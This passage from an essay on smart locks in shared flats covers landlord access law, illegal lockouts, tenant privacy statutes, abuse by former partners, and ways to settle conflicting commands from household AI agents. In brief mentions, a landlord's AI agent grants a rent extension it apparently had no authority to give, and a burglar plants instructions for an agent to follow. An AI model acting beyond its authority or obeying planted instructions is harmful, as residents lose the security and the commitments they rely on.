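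Participants in the earlier study easily understood that an unlocking lasts one minute. They were less sure whether the lock then returns to its previous state, goes to a default or stays as it is. When the researchers asked how they would explain the system to a house guest, the most common answer was that the keypad always works. A household would probably do well to choose equally simple rules, such as "the door always locks again after a minute", even though that would inconvenience the person carrying in the shopping.

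In both studies, the doors were imaginary and the features all served the same household. Zave and colleagues gave manual control priority partly because it guarantees that a person is present. A command from Tom's agent doesn't guarantee that, even if the agent reports that Tom is on the doorstep, so it should rank below intruder defence.

### When a landlord may open the door

Landlords often have a right of access, but that doesn't settle whether they may open the lock themselves. In *Plymouth Community Homes Limited v Lee Hammond* (County Court at Plymouth, 2026), a social landlord wanted to check a tenant's electrics and smoke alarms. The tenancy agreement required the tenant to give access at reasonable times and on reasonable notice, normally at least 24 hours except in an emergency, but he refused twice despite an injunction.

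The judge allowed the landlord to force or change the lock, but only after giving the tenant 48 hours' written notice and one more chance to open the door. The landlord also had to leave the flat secure and supply a free key to any new lock. Before deciding, the judge asked for details of any known vulnerabilities the tenant had, since a tenant may refuse entry because of illness.

English county courts disagree about whether they can authorise forced entry in such cases. One judge found in 2025 that they couldn't, and another found in March 2026 that they could. In Nearly Legal's *The King crossed the threshold* (2026), the housing solicitor Giles Peaker doubts the March decision, arguing that a tenant's duty to let the landlord in isn't the same as a landlord's forced entry, which includes damage to the property.

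Unlocking the door remotely would avoid the damage, but the landlord would still need a right to enter. The Plymouth judgment cites an older distinction between opening a door by its handle and forcing one that is locked. An agent that silently draws back the bolt doesn't fit either description well, and these cases leave the question open because they all involve ordinary locks. But the agent would skip every safeguard the judge imposed, including the tenant's last chance to answer the door.

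American landlords can also trespass in their own buildings. The law firm Dorsey reports that on 31 December 2025 the Iowa Supreme Court decided a case two tenants had brought over their landlord's repeated requests to show the flat to prospective tenants. One issue was how many trespasses had occurred, which would be easier to determine with a smart lock's log.

### Keys, apps and lockouts

Smart locks also make it easier to keep tenants out, because nobody has to visit the building. *NYC property manager agrees to pay* (Max, 2026) reports that a company agreed to more than $20,000 in penalties, without admitting wrongdoing, after New York's attorney general accused it of changing tenants' locks without a court order. The legal guide *Tenant Illegal Lockout Self Help Eviction Demand Letters* (Terms.Law, 2025) lists both changing the locks and deactivating a tenant's key fob as illegal lockouts.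 A landlord's AI agent told to deal with late rent therefore shouldn't be able to disable anyone's key.

In an earlier New York dispute over the technology itself, five Manhattan tenants sued after their landlords installed Latch smart locks at the lobby, mailroom and lift, according to Gothamist's *Hell's Kitchen Landlord Sued For Keyless Entry System Agrees To Provide Keys* (2019). The tenants feared that the app or keycards would track them. The owners said they wanted better security after a burglary, and that tenants could turn off location tracking. CBS News' *Hell's Kitchen Residents File Lawsuit Against Landlords Over Keyless Entry* reports that one tenant's 93-year-old husband couldn't use the app. The entrance that still took an ordinary key led to steep stairs, and his wife said he had fallen on them.

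In May 2019, the owners agreed to provide physical keys. The tenants' lawyer called this a victory for tenants throughout the city, but Digital Trends points out that a settlement sets no legal precedent.

The city has since passed the Tenant Data Privacy Act (New York City Council, *Tenant Data Privacy*, 2021), which forbids owners of apartment buildings to make tenants use a smart system to enter their own flats. Owners may not use information from the system to harass or evict anyone, and they generally have to destroy or anonymise entry records within 90 days. They also may not limit when people can enter the building "except as requested by a tenant". The exception doesn't specify which tenant, so if Ruth asked for a building-wide night lock, the wording wouldn't clearly protect Tom.

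The act gives tenants a right to sue only over the unlawful sale of their data, so they would need another legal basis to challenge a curfew. It also doesn't address whether an owner may unlock a flat remotely.

A state bill, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the multiple dwelling law* (2025), would go further by banning systems that work only through an app, requiring backup power or another way in, and fining owners up to $10,000 a day for using a smart lock to harass a tenant. The Senate passed it in May 2025. According to FastDemocracy's *Relates to the use of smart access systems* (2025), it was back with the Senate's rules committee in June 2026 and had not become law.

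California's courts may have to decide how much landlords can learn about tenants from digital locks. ACLU of Northern California's *San Francisco Tenants Union v. Smart Rent et al* (2025) announces a lawsuit accusing the landlord Equity Residential and its supplier SmartRent of violating tenants' constitutional right to privacy. One plaintiff had lived in his flat for almost six years when the landlord installed a digital lock. The complaint is about surveillance, but the lock's record of when people come and go would also help an agent choose when to enter unnoticed.

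### Partners and former partners

Tenancy law offers little protection when the person misusing the lock lives in the flat or used to. Abusive partners have harassed people by controlling home devices remotely, including after moving out. Milder and more serious misuse can look alike at first, because both begin with access that somebody gave willingly.

Default permissions tend to assume that the people in a household get along. In a survey described in Ruhr University Bochum's *More rules for the intelligent household*, participants thought a spouse should have almost all rights over the devices and a neighbour almost none. This suits most couples, but in the week after a violent separation the neighbour may be the safer person to have a key.

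If the account owner's commands always take priority, a man who set up the lock can still open the door after he moves out, or cancel his former partner's code while she is at work. The log would show the cancellation as a valid change by an authorised user.

Notifying every user could tell him when she leaves at night, or that she has created a code for a support worker, even though it seems fairer. If she removes him from the account, a notification could provoke him before she is safe. Personal agents would increase the risk, since his agent could query hers about access every few minutes, and the replies could reveal whether she was at home.

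Latch uses a more selective rule. The company said in a statement to CBS News that residents can see when guests, property managers and service workers enter a private home, but each resident's own entries are visible only to that resident. Ruth could therefore see when the landlord's plumber came in, while a former partner could not see when she did. The rule still depends on an up-to-date record of who lives there.

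The system could also treat remote control and personal entry separately. Any current resident could switch off everyone else's remote control of the door without giving a reason. An innocent flatmate would lose little, because their key would still work. Cancelling a key is far more serious, since an abuser could use the power to cancel keys to make the victim homeless. Cancellation should require the key holder's consent or a court order, and someone in danger should be able to get an order quickly. A victim who can't wait may still have to change the lock or leave, so no permission setting can replace outside help.

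### A plumber at half past ten

Ruth is asleep on one of her nights off, and her agent has instructions to keep the front door locked from 22:00 to 7:00. The landlord's agent has booked a plumber to fix a dripping pipe under the kitchen sink. The plumber arrives late, at 22:30, and the landlord's agent tells the lock to open. Tom is awake in his room, and Amir is away.

| Method | What happens | Main weakness |
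|---|---|---|
| Ranking, landlord first | The plumber walks in while Ruth sleeps | Ownership overrides the residents' safety and perhaps their legal rights |
| Ranking, residents first | The door stays locked and the pipe drips until morning | A burst pipe would get the same answer |
| Lease | The plumber gets one opening before 22:40, and the door locks again after a minute | Someone still has to decide whether to grant the lease |
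| Negotiation | The agents move the visit to 8:00 | The landlord may not honour the agreement |
| Escalation | Tom goes to the door and decides | Nobody may be awake to answer |

Ranking commands by function instead of ownership would put safety above security, so a water sensor would have to confirm any claim by the landlord's agent that the drip was a flood. The lease is useful for limiting the opening, but giving Ruth's agent an exclusive lease would be a mistake, because Tom couldn't get home if it blocked all other commands until seven.

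Chu and colleagues relax conflicting requirements instead of choosing between them, and for a lock, only the times can be relaxed. Their method shortens the period an "always" requirement covers, by starting it later or ending it earlier. Ruth's locked period could start at 22:40 instead of 22:00, which would let the plumber in but remove 40 minutes of protection when the door only needs to be open for one. For a visit at midnight, she would lose more than two hours. A single exception, with the door locked before and after, would work better.

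Negotiation gives the most convenient result if the drip can wait, but Ruth needs to know she can rely on the agreement. In *Landlord's AI Makes Rent Deal With Woman, Actual Landlord Breaks Deal*, Landymore (2026) reports that a landlord's AI agent in North Carolina gave a tenant until 30 November to pay overdue rent. The landlord evicted her anyway, and the leasing office reportedly told her that the AI had granted the extension by mistake. She has gone to court. To prevent such a reversal at the flat, the lock could store the agreement as a lease that starts at 8:00 and reject the landlord's commands until then.

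Tom is at home, so asking him is the best option that night. He can check who is outside, wake Ruth if he thinks she would object, and stay in the kitchen while the plumber works. If he doesn't reply, the door should stay locked unless there is an emergency. Half past ten at night is hardly a "reasonable time" for an ordinary repair, even if the landlord's agent had booked it for the afternoon.

### What a ban on unlocking costs

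Google avoids this dispute by forbidding agents to unlock doors. The ban is easy to enforce and protects households from an agent that misreads a message or follows instructions planted by a burglar. But an agent that is allowed to lock the door and not to unlock it can still shut Tom out while he is taking down the rubbish, and then can't let him back in.

The burden is much greater for someone who can't get to the door. A person whose carers come four times a day needs the door opened 1,460 times a year. If an agent made the wrong decision once in a thousand visits, it would leave a carer outside or admit the wrong person once or twice a year. Without the agent, the resident or somebody else has to handle every opening, and they will make mistakes too.

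Keypads and key fobs cover much of this need. New York's bill would entitle each tenant to four extra keys for guests and employees, including professional carers. These keys could expire, but the tenant could have them extended. Arranging keys in advance works less well when the regular carer is ill and the care agency sends a stranger at an hour's notice. An AI agent could issue a new code, but a platform that allowed this while forbidding "unlock" commands would still carry the same risk, because the code also opens the door.

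A narrower ban could let the agent prepare to unlock the door but require the resident to confirm by voice or with a button beside the bed. Someone who can't reliably do either could authorise named carers in advance for certain hours. That permission should come from the person who needs the care, because the account may belong to a landlord or to a relative who doesn't want anyone to visit.
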